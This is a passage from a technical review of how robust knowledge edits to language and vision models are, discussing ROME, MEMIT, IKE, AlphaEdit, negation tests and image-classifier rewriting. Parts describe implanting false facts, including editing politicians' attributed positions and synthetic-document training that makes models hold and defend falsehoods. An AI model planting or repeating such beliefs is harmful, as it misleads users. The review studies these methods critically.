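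They also put text in front of the question, either about 300 words from the subject's Wikipedia page, with the old answer removed, or a dialogue of a few turns based on that page. Noisier versions added a passage about another subject, chosen at random, or part of an unrelated conversation. An edit passes if the first sentence of the model's answer contains the new object. The table gives the share of edits that passed. The fine-tuning column comes from a smaller test with 1,000 facts, in which fine-tuning changed only one layer.

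| Prompt | ROME (%) | MEMIT (%) | SERAC (%) | IKE (%) | Fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Benchmark's own rewording | 74.7 | 78.2 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 70.5 |
| Cloze | 66.7 | 73.4 | 1.4 | 97.8 | 61.6 |
| Wikipedia text, then direct | 55.7 | 81.2 | 70.9 | 93.2 | 90.6 |
| Wikipedia text, then pronoun | 21.3 | 39.6 | 5.3 | 83.5 | 85.7 |
| Wikipedia text, then cloze | 24.7 | 43.9 | 0.4 | 98.3 | – |
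| User raises doubts | 16.9 | 24.2 | 9.0 | 1.3 | 7.1 |

All five methods look equally good in the first row, but each has a different weak point in the later rows. ROME and MEMIT attach the edit to the last token of the subject's name, so a question that contains only a pronoun doesn't trigger it directly. The name appears in the Wikipedia text, but the model has to carry the new answer from there to the question. When Ma and colleagues added a step that works out what the pronoun refers to, ROME's success on these questions rose from 21.0% to 36.8%. SERAC fails because its classifier doesn't recognise the cloze as a question about a stored edit and passes it to the original model, which gives its original answer.

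IKE puts the new fact into the prompt, so the model has access to it whatever form the question takes. Its 98.3% success on a cloze after Wikipedia text is probably too high and may be an error in the table, since its success on the cloze with the three other kinds of context was between 74.7% and 79.4%.

Fine-tuning a single layer did better than MEMIT when Wikipedia text preceded the prompt, and much better when a pronoun replaced the subject's name. This is surprisingly strong for a baseline, but Ma and colleagues didn't measure locality in this test, meaning whether answers that should stay the same did. A model that gave the new answer to every question about the subject would also score well, and plain fine-tuning is known to change answers beyond the intended edit.

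The model doesn't always go back to the old answer when an edit fails. When Wikipedia text came before the prompt, the ROME-edited model gave the old answer to 26.3% of CounterFact's direct prompts. But on zsRE questions that followed a simulated dialogue, it gave the new answer to 15.1% and the old one to 0.8%, so at least 84% of its answers contained neither.

These failures also occur when the new fact is true. Ma and colleagues repeated some of the tests with GPT-J and facts that changed between 2021 and 2023. ROME succeeded on all the direct prompts but only 37.0% of the clozes.

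### Popular facts

Facts about well-known subjects are harder to edit robustly. Ma and colleagues sorted CounterFact edits by three measures of popularity: monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, the number of links the subject has in Wikidata (a public database of facts), and the number of two-step paths between subject and object in Wikidata. Success on direct prompts stayed high at every level of popularity. On the benchmark's reworded prompts, ROME's success for the most popular facts was about 14, 21 and 9 points below its average on the three measures, and MEMIT's was about 11, 13 and 7 points below.

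A likely reason is that the model learned popular facts more thoroughly, so the old answer competes more strongly with the new one. The direct evidence is modest, since for most relations a fact's popularity had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3 with whether the unedited model could recall it.

Benchmark results are probably too optimistic for the facts people most want to correct. CounterFact and zsRE contain many subjects with 100 to 1,000 page views a month, whereas standard question-answering datasets have more subjects with 10,000 to 100,000. Many of the "old facts" in CounterFact may also not be in the model, which would leave an edit little to replace. The unedited Llama-2-7B-chat completed only 31.8% of the direct prompts with the old answer, and 57.0% when the prompt included instructions and worked examples.

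### A single distracting sentence

A Wikipedia page mixes helpful and distracting material, so it is hard to tell what causes the damage. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reduced the context to one sentence of at most 20 words, placed before the prompt. Its dataset, CHED, extends CounterFact with sentences that mention the subject, the old object, the new object, or something that Wikidata links to one of these. If an edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, the added sentence might be about FIBA, the international basketball federation.

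The researchers who developed CoRE, a variant of MEMIT, made 1,000 edits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They counted an edit as successful only if the model's next 50 tokens contained the new object and never mentioned the old one. CoRE fits each edit using preceding texts that include the subject, old object and new object, and penalises differences between the hidden states these texts produce.

| Sentence in front of the prompt mentions | Unedited model (%) | MEMIT (%) | CoRE (%) |
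|---|---|---|---|
| (no sentence) | 1.3 | 90.9 | 92.4 |
| the subject | 1.1 | 86.4 | 89.0 |
| the old object | 0.4 | 46.4 | 55.4 |
| something linked to the old object | 0.9 | 72.7 | 83.1 |
| the new object | 40.1 | 93.6 | 95.1 |
| something linked to the new object | 13.0 | 88.0 | 93.2 |

Naming the old object halves MEMIT's success rate, and mentioning something linked to that object lowers the rate by 18 points. Park and colleagues ran a control in which the sentence came from the user and only the first ten tokens of output counted. MEMIT's success rate was 73.9% after a sentence containing a word linked to the old object, 85.2% when they replaced that word with a random one, and 87.4% after an unrelated sentence, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the drop. The source of the sentence also mattered, since success after the linked sentence was 86.5% without the chat format that marks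 it as the user's. Park and colleagues suspect that training models to please users makes them give more weight to what users mention.

With the same kind of sentence and no chat format, MEMIT scored 86.5% in the ten-token test but 72.7% over fifty tokens. Much of the loss in the table therefore seems to come from models that give the new answer first and mention the old one later.

Park and colleagues say little about their results for the unedited model, but those results provide a control that most of this literature lacks. Without any context, the unedited model almost never names the false object. After one sentence that mentions it, the model names it and omits the true object in 40.1% of cases, a rise of 39 points. By comparison, mentioning the old object lowers the score of MEMIT's edits by 45 points. When the context uses linked words instead, the figures are 12 and 18 points.

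This comparison is rough. The unedited model didn't know some of the facts to begin with, which makes it easier to divert. But an edited model fails as soon as it mentions the old object, whereas the unedited model counts as diverted only if it also leaves out the true one. I still expect a good part of the sensitivity to context to come from the language model itself rather than from the edit.

Some methods do better on this test but damage the model. EMMET, a batch version of ROME, still succeeded on 78.0% of the edits after a sentence naming the old object, but the model's average score on five general benchmarks fell from 49.9% to 7.4%. *SUIT* (2025) reports average scores of 74.5% for MEMIT, 91.0% for AlphaEdit and 93.7% for its own method across CHED's six kinds of sentence. These scores can't be compared with those in the table above. After a mention of the old object, MEMIT scores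 73.6% in *SUIT* but 46.4% in Park and colleagues' test, so the setup or the scoring must differ.

### Conversations that bring back the old fact

An edited model can return to the old fact during a conversation even if nobody disputes the new one. Ma and colleagues staged 50 conversations with Llama-2-7B-chat, each after a successful MEMIT edit. GPT-4 played a user who asked about related matters for up to five turns without revealing either answer, and human annotators read the transcripts. In 38% of the conversations, the model first gave the new answer and later reverted to the old one. In another 22%, it retracted the new answer without settling on either. One edit changed the model's answer for the author of the novel *Misery* to Richard Dawkins. The model correctly said that Dawkins is a biologist, then contradicted itself about who wrote the book.

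The annotators also found hallucinations in 78% of the conversations, such as the claim that the United Kingdom borders China. That figure is hard to interpret because the study had no matching conversations with the unedited model, and a model of this size makes false statements anyway. The 38% is more informative, although 50 conversations are a small sample. GPT-4 was told to look for confusion, so an ordinary user would probably cause fewer reversions.

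Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, measured how often a model states the new answer and then retracts it in the same reply. For example, one model edited to say that cricket was invented in Australia instead of England answered "Australia", then explained that cricket was actually created in England. They used ordinary questions and a harder probe, which offers the old and new answers as options and tells the model to answer and discuss the subject, in either order.

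In LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, between 4.1% and 29.3% of edits led to such a retraction on ordinary questions, depending on the method. With retractions on the harder probe included, the rate was 24.2% for MEMIT, 29.4% for AlphaEdit and 47.3% for AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA. These rates cover only edits that worked on ordinary questions, so failed edits don't inflate them. But an edit counts as retracted if any one of several replies contains a retraction, so the rate grows with the number of prompts.

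Li and colleagues then took an unedited Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, made it begin its reply with the false answer, and let it continue. It retracted the answer in up to 95.6% of cases. They conclude that overwriting isolated facts is flawed in itself, however good the editing method. This doesn't follow, because an unedited model should correct a false sentence. It is more useful to compare this model with edited versions of it, which retracted the answer in about 30% of cases for both MEMIT and AlphaEdit. If an edit only forced the first few words of the answer, the edited models should retract it about as often as the unedited one. The edits therefore do change more than the opening words, at least in most cases.

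The unedited model's retraction rate fell to 6.6% when the prompt included an invented news story explaining how the change happened. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the causal explanation. But their stories also state the new answer and call the old one obsolete, so the model may have been following its prompt, as it does with IKE.

Telling a model to reason before it answers can have a similar effect to telling it to talk about the subject. In *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) edited the political positions that models attribute to public figures, for example so that a model would say Kamala Harris opposes higher taxes on the wealthy. After ROME edits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose the new position in 94.5% of multiple-choice questions. When told to analyse the evidence first, it gave passing answers only 33.0%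 of the time. Part of that drop comes from stricter scoring, because the analysis also had to support the chosen position.

### When the user objects

Every method in Ma and colleagues' table does badly when the user raises doubts, including IKE, which otherwise does well. IKE gave the new answer in 1.3% of these cases and the old one in 49.3%. IKE depends on the model following its prompt, and here a later part of the prompt contradicts the edit.

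The two prompts are severe. In one, the user says that the correct answer is clearly something else and asks the model to think again. In the other, the user states the old answer, and the prompt includes a ready-made reply in which the model agrees and apologises. To follow the first prompt or stay consistent with the second, the model has to drop the edit. Low scores therefore reflect how readily the model defers to the user as well as how well the edit holds.

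Results also vary considerably between models. In Llama-2-13B-chat, ROME's success under doubt was 44.8% and MEMIT's 58.7%, more than twice as high as in the 7B model. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, scored the two doubt prompts separately on 120 CounterFact edits. SAKE and MEGA, the last two methods in the table, shift the model's hidden states towards the new answer instead of changing its weights. They do this only when a detector classifies an input as within an edit's scope.

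| Method | GPT-2 XL, first doubt prompt (%) | GPT-2 XL, second (%) | LLaMA2-7B, first (%) | LLaMA2-7B, second (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 36 | 7 | 3 | 41 |
| MEMIT | 25 | 3 | 12 | 54 |
| IKE | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| SAKE | 99 | 99 | 92 | 96 |
| MEGA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 |

For both ROME and MEMIT, the two models differ in which of the two prompts is harder. A single "doubt" score is therefore little use for judging an editing method unless the prompt and model are reported with it.

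SAKE and MEGA lose hardly any edits, which makes sense because they reapply the edit whenever a detector recognises the subject matter. This doesn't mean that the model can combine the edited fact with others. When Cao, Wang and Schütze tested this on another dataset, MEGA's success rate in LLaMA2-7B was 7% on one type of question and 25% on the other.

Repeated objections do more damage than a single one. Cao, Yin and colleagues score each answer 0 if it fails to state the edited position, 1 if it states the position without consistent evidence, and 2 if it also supports the position. In Llama 3.1, a single challenge with no earlier conversation lowered the average score only from 0.99 to 0.91 for ROME's edits, but from 1.00 to 0.48 for fine-tuning.

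They then tested a more persuasive kind of edit, in which the new position comes with supporting evidence invented by the model. With ROME, this version scored 1.71 on the opening question of a conversation, 0.65 after one challenge and 0.0 after a second. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the scores were 1.84, 1.09 and 0.57. An edit that seems secure after one challenge may therefore be gone after another, so testers who expect users to argue should include at least two challenges.

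None of these comparisons includes an unedited model that faces the same objections to facts it learned in training. Ma and colleagues print one example in which the unedited model keeps the right answer, but one example doesn't show how often this happens. Cao, Yin and colleagues themselves point out that chat models tend to agree with insistent users. If a model gives up true facts nearly as often as edited ones, the remedy is to make the model less compliant, and a better editing method would help little.

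### Negation and true/false questions

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu and colleagues make the more fundamental criticism that edits may not store facts at all. They compare editing with adversarial attacks, in which a tiny change to an image makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Both use a small change to produce a chosen output. They argue that the editing objective doesn't teach the model when *not* to give the new answer, so an edit may only link the subject to a word. In that case, a model edited to give English as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue would answer "English" to any sufficiently similar prompt, including "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not".

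The way these methods work makes this plausible. The key at "Darrieux" depends only on the text up to that point, so the edited layer returns the same value there whether "is" or "is not" follows. Only computation at later tokens can depend on the "not". But the same is true of the unedited matrix $W$ and the old answer, so the rest of the model may handle negation as well for an edited fact as for an original one.

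Liu and colleagues tested nine locate-then-edit methods on four datasets, making 2,000 edits in batches of 100 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They edited each model with either the plain statement or its negation, then tested it with either form. The table shows how often the Llama model produced the new object after MEMIT edits. The two middle columns show cases where it should not have produced it.

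| Dataset | Plain edit, plain test (%) | Plain edit, negated test (%) | Negated edit, plain test (%) | Negated edit, negated test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 81.5 | 97.8 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 | 94.8 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 79.0 | 95.6 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 43.6 | 73.7 |

On three of the four datasets, the edited model usually produces the new object even after "not". On the fourth, Wiki-Counterfact, the nine methods produced it in only 4% to 8% of cases in Llama, which contradicts Liu and colleagues' claim that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. MEMIT's rate on Wiki-Counterfact rises from 6.2% to 80.3% if the test checks only whether the new object is more probable than the old one, as CounterFact's rule does. So after "not", the new object is still usually more probable than the old one, but the model usually writes something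 else.

Liu and colleagues don't report how the unedited model completes the negated prompts, and the experiment lacks two baselines.

The unedited model might already produce "English" after "is not", a sensible completion if its original answer is French, so some of the 69.4% could predate the edit. It might also produce "French" after "is not" if negation has little effect on its output, in which case it would be treating its original facts just as it treats the edited ones. If it gave its original answer after "not" in 65% of cases, the edited model's 69.4% would look like an ordinary weakness of language models, whereas a rate of 5% would mean that Liu and colleagues had shown a serious defect in editing. Their data don't show which explanation is right.

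The negated edits are somewhat better evidence. The editing method received a prompt containing "is not" and a target such as "English", and the edited model then answered the plain question with the target in 81.5% of the CounterFact cases. The unedited model would rarely do that. Park and colleagues found that the same Llama model gave the new object in response to only 1.3% of plain CounterFact prompts, though under a stricter scoring rule. The edit evidently stored a preference for the target word and largely ignored the "not". The method may not have been able to avoid this, because the underlying model may barely distinguish the two prompts.

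Cao, Yin and colleagues did run the unedited model on both forms of their questions, but their test can't settle the matter either, because a model can pass both forms by merely repeating the edited sentence. If the edit makes Harris oppose a tax, "Harris opposes it" is the right reply both to "Does she oppose it?" and to "Does she support it?".

Another of their tests supports Liu and colleagues' argument more directly. After using ROME to edit a politician's position on one issue, they asked Llama 3.1 about the same politician's position on a different issue. The score for the original, correct position fell from 1.73 in the unedited model to 0.08. When they asked about other politicians' positions on the edited issue, the score for the correct position fell from 1.74 to 0.75. The edit affected answers about the same politician much more than answers about the same issue, which is what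 we would expect if the key encodes the subject but not the rest of the question.

In their second test, Liu and colleagues ask the edited model whether a statement such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true or false. The model should answer "true", a word that was not part of the edit. On CounterFact, MEMIT's success rate fell from 98.2% with the usual prompt to 64.6% with the true-or-false prompt in Llama, and from 93.4% to 37.3% in Qwen. On MQuAKE, most methods scored below 35% in both models.

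This test only partly accounts for the model's earlier answers. Liu and colleagues drop statements that the model called true both before and after the edit, but keep those that it called true before and false afterwards. This lowers the score. Suppose the model calls 20 of 100 statements true before the edits and 70 true afterwards, including 14 of the original 20. Dropping those 14 leaves 86 statements, of which the model calls 56 true, so the score is 65% instead of 70%.

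A bias of that size can't explain a fall from 93% to 37%. A general tendency not to answer "true" might explain more of it, and the large gap between Llama and Qwen suggests that the base model matters. A tester could measure that tendency by asking the unedited model to judge facts it can already state correctly and counting how many it calls true.

### How firmly a model can hold an implanted fact

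Edits may be shallow because editing exposes the model to so little text. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared AlphaEdit and prompting with a much more extensive procedure, synthetic document fine-tuning, in *Believe It or Not*. For each false fact, they had a language model write about 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbooks, in which the fact is true. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The 24 facts ranged from plausible recent events to blatant errors such as an inverse cube law of gravity.

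Slocum and colleagues challenged the model in three ways. They told it that its recent training had contained something false and that it should answer from common sense. They asked it to find the error in a text that assumed the false fact. They also used another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, to argue against the fact for four turns and point out contradictions.

Models that had learned the false fact from documents usually kept it in all three tests, and sometimes tried to convince their opponent. Warning them that the fact might be false only slightly reduced how often they stated it. Models given the fact in a prompt used it readily in ordinary tasks, such as writing code for an oven, but often abandoned it when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly even before any challenge, because it often changed one consequence of a fact without making the model's other answers consistent with it.

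The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage relative to the other methods. It accepts only single statements with a subject and an object, so Slocum and colleagues had to break their description of each fact, which ran to several paragraphs, into many separate edits. AlphaEdit might do better on a single isolated fact. The procedures also use vastly different amounts of text, tens of thousands of documents in one case and a handful of short statements in the other. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that any change made after the original training must be superficial. Slocum and colleagues also tested what made the document method work, and found that the variety of the documents was a main reason models applied the fact so widely.

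Edits were less robust the more the new fact conflicted with the model's other knowledge. This fits the finding that edits to popular facts are less robust, although popularity and implausibility aren't the same thing. A model trained to treat the inverse cube law as true used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

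## Testing the edited model on corrupted and unfamiliar inputs

An edit may make a model perform worse on corrupted inputs that have nothing to do with the edit, such as a blurred photograph or a misspelt question. Changing the words around an edited fact tests whether the edit holds, but not whether it has harmed the rest of the model in this way. Most of the evidence on this comes from image classifiers, because computer vision researchers already had standard sets of corrupted pictures.

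### Rewriting a classifier's response to snow

Some early edits to image classifiers were meant to help a model handle unfamiliar inputs. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) edited VGG16, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The network made mistakes when classifying vehicles on snowy roads. The researchers took one picture of a police van, replaced the road with snow texture, and changed a single layer so that the layer's output for the snowy road matched its output for the original road.

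The update has the same form as ROME's, since both build on Bau and colleagues' 2020 method for image generators. The keys are the layer's inputs at the snowy positions in the altered picture, and the values are its outputs at the same positions in the original. The new weights are $W + \Lambda(C^{-1}d)^T$, where $d$ is the main direction of the keys. Because the layer may be nonlinear, Santurkar and colleagues search for $\Lambda$ by gradient descent instead of solving for it. The method worked better still when they matched the outputs across the whole picture, probably because this also keeps the layer's output steady where there is no snow.

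After the edit, VGG16 made fewer errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow, although the example showed only a police van. Fine-tuning on the same example did not help. In a larger test with artificially altered pictures, rewriting with three examples from one class often cut errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning usually caused more errors in those classes than it fixed.

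Snow can also be a legitimate clue, for example in photographs of skiing. Of ImageNet's 50,000 test images, 246 contained snow, and accuracy on these fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, or three fewer pictures classified correctly. Santurkar and colleagues conclude that the edit doesn't affect such images disproportionately, but three pictures are too few to show this. The drop of 1.2 points is also almost five times the 0.25-point drop in overall accuracy that they allowed when choosing settings in their larger test.

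They also edited CLIP, which matches pictures to text descriptions and can therefore classify pictures into any classes a user names. A paper note with "iPod" written on it made CLIP label household objects as iPods. Rewriting the model to treat the word as a blank area corrected every such error in their test, again using one example. Fine-tuning several layers also corrected many of the errors, but it could make the model link the word to the object in the training picture or become worse at recognising real iPods.

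### Blurring everything else

In both cases, Santurkar and colleagues tested the model on the disturbance they had edited it to handle. Brown and colleagues later studied how edited models perform under other disturbances. They first presented the work at a 2023 workshop as *Robustness of edited neural networks*.

Brown and colleagues edited VGG16 and vision transformers (ViTs), which apply the transformer architecture to patches of an image. One edit was the vehicles-on-snow task. The others were generated automatically: one model detects a concept in a picture, such as a mountain, and a second model repaints it in another style, such as autumn trees. Combining 17 concepts with 8 styles gives 136 edits. They also adapted CLIP to three tasks on which it had done badly: reading handwritten digits (MNIST), reading house numbers in photographs (SVHN) and estimating distances in driving scenes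 (KITTI).

These edits are much broader than replacing one fact. In the repainting tasks, the training set contains ten pictures from every class that has enough of them. The test is also easier than Santurkar and colleagues' version, because the edited model has seen examples from every class it is tested on.

Brown and colleagues used three variants of ImageNet as unfamiliar inputs. ImageNet-C contains ordinary test pictures with added noise, blur, simulated weather or digital distortion. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of the usual objects, and ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Brown and colleagues also ran the ImageNet-C scripts on the pictures for the repainting tasks, applying 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths to produce 95 corrupted versions of each test set.

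The original-task OOD penalty compares two models, while the editing-task penalty compares two sets of images, so the two penalties can give opposite results. These invented figures show an example in which the same classifier was edited in two ways, A and B, to recognize vehicles on snow.

| Test pictures (invented figures) | Unedited (%) | After edit A (%) | After edit B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
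| ImageNet, clear | 72 | 70 | 71 |
| ImageNet, blurred | 48 | 41 | 46 |
| Vehicles on snow, clear | 55 | 82 | 78 |
| Vehicles on snow, blurred | 38 | 64 | 54 |

The original-task penalty is 41 − 48 = −7 points for edit A and 46 − 48 = −2 for edit B, so B does less harm to the rest of the classifier. The editing-task penalty is 64 − 82 = −18 points for A and 54 − 78 = −24 for B, so edit B is more sensitive to blur. Neither penalty measures how much of the improvement over the unedited model remains under blur. On blurred pictures, A still beats the unedited model by 26 points, close to its 27-point gain on clear ones, while B's gain shrinks from 23 points to 16.

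The unedited classifier also loses 17 points when the snow pictures are blurry, so a negative editing-task penalty is not by itself evidence that editing made a model less robust. The penalty is useful only when compared across methods or with the unedited model's own loss. The last term of the printed formula for this penalty mistakenly uses the original task's pictures, although the accompanying text describes a loss on the editing task.

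### Which edits cost the most robustness

Brown and colleagues report their results in charts, so the findings here are comparisons without exact figures. Every editing method produced negative penalties of both kinds. On the original task, the negative penalty is evidence of harm, because the edited models did worse than the unedited one on the same corrupted pictures.

The loss of accuracy on blurred pictures is weaker evidence that the models became more sensitive to corruption. Accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet usually rises and falls with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, and Brown and colleagues saw a similar relation in their edited models. Some of the loss on blurred pictures would therefore probably have shown up on clear pictures too.

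In VGG16, rewriting reduced performance on the original task less than fine-tuning did. Brown and colleagues attribute this to how little rewriting can change, since it adds only a low-rank matrix to one layer, whereas full fine-tuning can change every weight. But according to the chart's caption, the fine-tuning was also limited to one layer. If the caption is right, the advantage comes from the low rank of the change and not from leaving the other layers alone.

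To find out how much the low rank contributes, Brown and colleagues built a simpler method, direct low-rank editing. It adds a product $UV^T$ to one layer's weights and trains both $U$ and $V$ by gradient descent, without ROME's covariance matrix or any theory of keys and values. Its results were close enough to rewriting's that they concluded much of rewriting's effectiveness comes from the restriction on rank. But it had worse editing-task penalties than the other methods in both VGG16 and the ViT, so tightly constraining the weights doesn't guarantee a robust edit, even if it protects other behaviour.

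The choice of layer also mattered, and the best layer differed between tasks. Fine-tuning some single layers of CLIP left it less accurate on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R than fine-tuning the whole model. Restricting an edit to one layer is therefore not a safeguard unless the tester has compared layers.

### Taking only part of an edit

Someone who finds that an edit does too much damage can apply a fraction of it. Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, fine-tuned CLIP on a new task and then mixed the old weights $W$ with the new weights $W'$:

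$$W_\alpha = (1-\alpha)W + \alpha W' = W + \alpha(W' - W).$$

The interpolated model is the original model at $\alpha = 0$ and the fully fine-tuned one at $\alpha = 1$. The researchers chose $\alpha$ by measuring accuracy on held-out pictures from both the new task and an old one. Across nine tasks, a large version of CLIP gained between 15 and 60 percentage points on the new task and lost less than one point on ImageNet. Stopping the fine-tuning early or lowering the learning rate gives much the same trade-off, but trying another setting means training again, whereas interpolation provides the whole range from one training run.

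This method, called PAINT, also made CLIP more robust to misleading text. Ilharco and colleagues trained the model on pictures with wrong class names pasted on, then tested it on photographs of 110 scenes in which real objects had misleading notes attached. Accuracy on the photographs rose by 41 points, even though the training hadn't covered those classes of object, and ImageNet accuracy again fell by less than a point. Such transfer isn't certain, since in one of eight pairs of related datasets, training on one set of satellite pictures lowered accuracy on the other by 1.3 points.

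Ilharco and colleagues measured how much editing hurt performance on other tasks, mainly using ordinary pictures. Brown and colleagues added tests on corrupted pictures and a variant of the method, 1-layer interpolation (1-LI), which fine-tunes a single layer before mixing its original and fine-tuned weights. Since the other layers stay the same, the interpolated edit changes that layer's output for a given input by the mixing coefficient $\alpha$ times the change from the full edit.

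Brown and colleagues found that as $\alpha$ grew, accuracy on the new task generally rose and accuracy on ImageNet fell, even though later layers are nonlinear and accuracy need not change smoothly with $\alpha$. They note that one can prove a version of this when only the last layer changes. For earlier layers, the evidence is only experimental. When only the last layer changes, the class scores are linear in the weights, and the usual loss (cross-entropy) is a convex function of the scores, so the loss along the line from $W$ to $W'$ is a convex function of $\alpha$. If fine-tuning has reached the lowest loss for the new task, the minimum is at $\alpha = 1$, so that loss can only fall or stay level as $\alpha$ grows from 0 to 1. Similarly, if $W$ minimises the original loss, that loss can only rise or stay level as $\alpha$ grows.

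The curves of ImageNet accuracy against new-task accuracy also bulged outwards, so a partial edit is often a better trade-off than a full one. For example, if the full edit raises new-task accuracy by 40 points and lowers ImageNet accuracy by 8 (invented figures again), the setting that raises new-task accuracy by 20 points lowers ImageNet accuracy by less than 4.

On ordinary images, interpolating all of CLIP kept more ImageNet accuracy than 1-LI did at the same accuracy on the new task, for both MNIST and SVHN. On KITTI, fine-tuning a single later layer did better. Later layers did poorly on SVHN, and earlier ones worked better.

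For all three tasks, 1-LI on some layers kept higher accuracy than whole-model interpolation on the shifted pictures in ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, at least for some values of $\alpha$. The charts compare the two methods at equal $\alpha$, which favours 1-LI if the single layer has learned less of the new task by that point. But on two of the tasks, whole-model interpolation should have had the higher ImageNet-C accuracy at every $\alpha$, based on the usual relation between accuracy on clear and shifted pictures, and it didn't. Brown and colleagues suggest that editing one layer may preserve some robustness beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts, and they leave this for further work.

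### How far the image results reach

The most important limit, which Brown and colleagues acknowledge, is that they tested no language models. Their rewriting method is closely related to ROME, but they used many pictures to change how a classifier treats snow or mountains. The experiments don't show how much robustness a language model loses when someone changes one fact.

They also disclose several faults in the experiments. They made the repainted training pictures from ImageNet's validation set, and ImageNet-C contains corrupted copies of that same set. The overlap was 0.215% of the set on average and 1.04% at most. Any effect would have raised the edited models' accuracy, so the overlap can't explain why it was lower. Their version of rewriting subtracted the average from the keys before computing the matrix $C$, which the original method doesn't do. They suspect this made little difference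 because nearby layers already normalise the keys, but they hadn't checked. They also didn't remove pictures that repainting had made unrecognisable even to a person.

Brown and colleagues also weakened their comparison of methods by using the editing task's validation pictures both to decide when to keep a set of weights and to report accuracy for the best layer. This makes every method look somewhat better than it would on new pictures, and it favours methods whose results vary a lot between attempts. Results did vary for rewriting and direct low-rank editing, which were run about ten times with different random starting points.

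### Later tests of vision and vision-language models

The trade-off between confining an edit and making it generalise reappears in later work on vision transformers. In *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) corrected one misclassified picture at a time, such as a volleyball scene that the model had labelled as basketball, and then checked whether the edit also corrected similar pictures. Their benchmark has 2,354 natural photographs and two sets of AI-generated pictures, 860 in the style of oil paintings and 1,092 under stage lighting.

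To measure locality, the researchers used 2,071 pictures from ImageNet, ImageNet-R and a set of sketches, all chosen because the unedited model was uncertain about them. They avoided the full ImageNet validation set because most of its pictures are easy, and an edit rarely changes the model's answer to them. Uncertain cases make the test more sensitive, because a small change to the weights can alter a close decision but not one where the model scores the right class far above the others. Blur and noise often narrow that margin, which may be why damage that is hard to detect on clear pictures shows up on corrupted ones.

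Most methods corrected the model's answer for the chosen picture nearly every time, but few achieved both good generalisation and good locality. LoRA preserved other answers but generalised poorly. ROME, designed for language models that process text from left to right, transferred badly to ViTs. MEND changed too many other answers after edits based on natural photographs, and generalised poorly after edits based on AI-generated ones.

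Yang, Huang and colleagues had the best results with a separate network that selects which weights to edit. Changing fewer weights, from 12.4% of the model down to 0.83%, improved locality but worsened generalisation. This supports Brown and colleagues' finding that constrained edits do less damage, but it also suggests that they do less damage simply because they have less effect overall. Selecting weights at random worked much worse than the trained selection when edits changed less than 1.65% of the weights.

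For models that take both images and text, robustness tests of edits mostly use new images of the same thing. *MMKE-Bench* (2025), for example, repeats the edited question with another image of the same entity. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) adapts ImageNet-C's corruption tests to such models, but it studies training rather than editing.

*Beyond Binary Edits* (2026) comes closer, because it builds disturbances into the edit. Its method joins the internal representations of the picture and the question into one vector $z$. It then looks for a small disturbance $\delta$ that makes the new answer as unlikely as possible:

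$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \text{loss}(z + \delta).$$

The method repeats this from several random starting points and trains the edited layer to give nearly the same output for all the disturbed versions. The limit $\epsilon$ must be small enough that $z + \delta$ still represents the same question, and the method sets it using a separate model that compares meanings. The method did better than existing ones on benchmark datasets. But it measures generality by whether an edit carries over to equivalent pictures and questions, which is different from testing the edit on blurred or noisy ones.

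### Scrambled names and crafted prompts in language models

Few studies have tested edited language models on corrupted text. In the closest test, *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) changed how the edited subject's name appeared in the prompt. After an edit that places Slovenia in Antarctica, for instance, they might ask about the "Republic of Slovenia", shuffle the tokens in "Slovenia", or put 512 tokens of unrelated text before the question. Edits that worked on the original prompt often failed after each kind of change.

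Small changes to a name can matter this much because the size of ROME's shift depends on the overlap $k^T C^{-1} q$ between the stored key and the new prompt's key. Yan and colleagues measured a normalised version of this overlap, which is 1 for the original prompt. It was generally below 0.4 for rephrased or shuffled names and between 0.2 and 0.9 after long unrelated text. At an overlap of 0.4, the layer makes only about 40% of the intended shift, which may be too little to replace the old answer.

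An edit that has no effect on a shuffled name may be working correctly, because the shuffled name no longer has the same meaning. Yan and colleagues partly acknowledge this. A fair test would count only misspellings that the unedited model still understands, as shown by its still giving its original answer.

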